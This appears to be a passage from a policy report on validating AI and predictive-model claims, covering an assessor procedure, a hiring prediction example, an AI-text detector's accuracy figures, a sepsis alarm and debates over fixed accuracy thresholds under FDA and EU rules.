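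| Assessor | Examine whether the evidence supports the claimed use |

The assessor should be independent when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested, or the institution has an incentive to reach a favourable answer. When a person challenges a decision, the institution has to show that it had good grounds for it, and the person doesn't have to prove that the system is wrong about them.

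Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence. This involves three claims: that the model can predict who will stay, that a low score reveals a lack of diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The test on past employees supports only the first claim, and only for people the employer had chosen to hire.

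More records of the same kind can't establish the claim about diligence. Let $o$ be everything in the records and $z$ the hidden trait. Any account of how they relate can be written as

$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o).$$

The records determine $p(o)$, the pattern of what the employer observed, but not $q$, the relation between diligence and that pattern. People might leave because they lack diligence, or equally diligent people might leave because of long commutes. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, so even a model with no errors couldn't show which is true. The employer would need different evidence, such as a direct measure of how people work, or a well-supported reason to rule out one explanation.

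Under the proposal, an assessor can reach four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but lacks sufficient evidence, the institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend reliance on it and reconsider past decisions. In the hiring example, the employer would have to drop the claim about diligence and couldn't reject applicants automatically without further evidence.

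Workado's detector could have received two of these findings. On the evidence in the complaint, the 98.3% figure might support a limited claim about research abstracts written by ChatGPT, but the 74.5% figure contradicts the same claim about marketing text.

Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold. The assessor has to justify what evidence each case requires by considering the claim, how severe the errors are, who suffers them, whether the harm is reversible, and what the alternatives are. Where feasible, the assessor should set this standard before testing. Nobody has yet tried the procedure, and Mukundan and colleagues say that completing the template does not by itself provide assurance.

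### Whether firms need a fixed threshold

Companies could object that case-by-case judgement doesn't tell them beforehand what score will be good enough. A firm may spend two years building a system and learn that its score is too low only when a regulator says so, and a small firm can't easily absorb that loss.

Existing rules do little to settle what the law requires of a stated accuracy. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that the standards for competent and reliable evidence about AI performance are still developing. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's terms "appropriate" and "state of the art" as normative standards, and such terms leave a lot to interpretation.

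A universal accuracy threshold would let useless systems pass and exclude useful ones, though it would give firms certainty. The updated sepsis alarm in Oregon caught 60% of sepsis cases, and 26% of its alarms were right. Sepsis occurred in 6.4% of hospital encounters, so these figures imply that the alarm classified about 86% of encounters correctly. An alarm that never went off would have classified about 94% correctly. If the law required 90% accuracy, the alarm that never went off would pass and the real one would fail. Workado's detector would also pass if the company could choose the test.

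A threshold for one narrow task is easier to defend. For a sepsis alarm that sends a nurse to the bedside, a regulator could set a minimum share of cases the alarm must catch and a maximum number of false alarms per correct one. Experts would have to agree on those numbers for every task, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that there is generally no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates. For now, such thresholds are probably feasible only for common, well-studied uses.

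The objection is stronger when it concerns consistency. Two assessors might reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, so a firm's outcome would depend on which assessor got its file. Mukundan and colleagues list this among the questions that still need testing. Regulators could test it fairly cheaply by giving several assessors the same files and comparing their decisions before any of those decisions counted.

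Firms could also get much of the certainty they want by agreeing on a plan with the regulator before testing. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the model's risk and their proposed tests with the agency early, so they can learn what evidence it expects before paying to collect it. These discussions take a lot of expert staff time and don't guarantee approval. The agreement is also of little use unless it includes pass marks, and Utah's contract with Doctronic had none.

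In the EU, most providers assess their own systems and have no regulator with whom to agree a plan. The main exception will be regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test systems under official supervision. Each member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027, four months before the accuracy requirement starts to apply to stand-alone systems.
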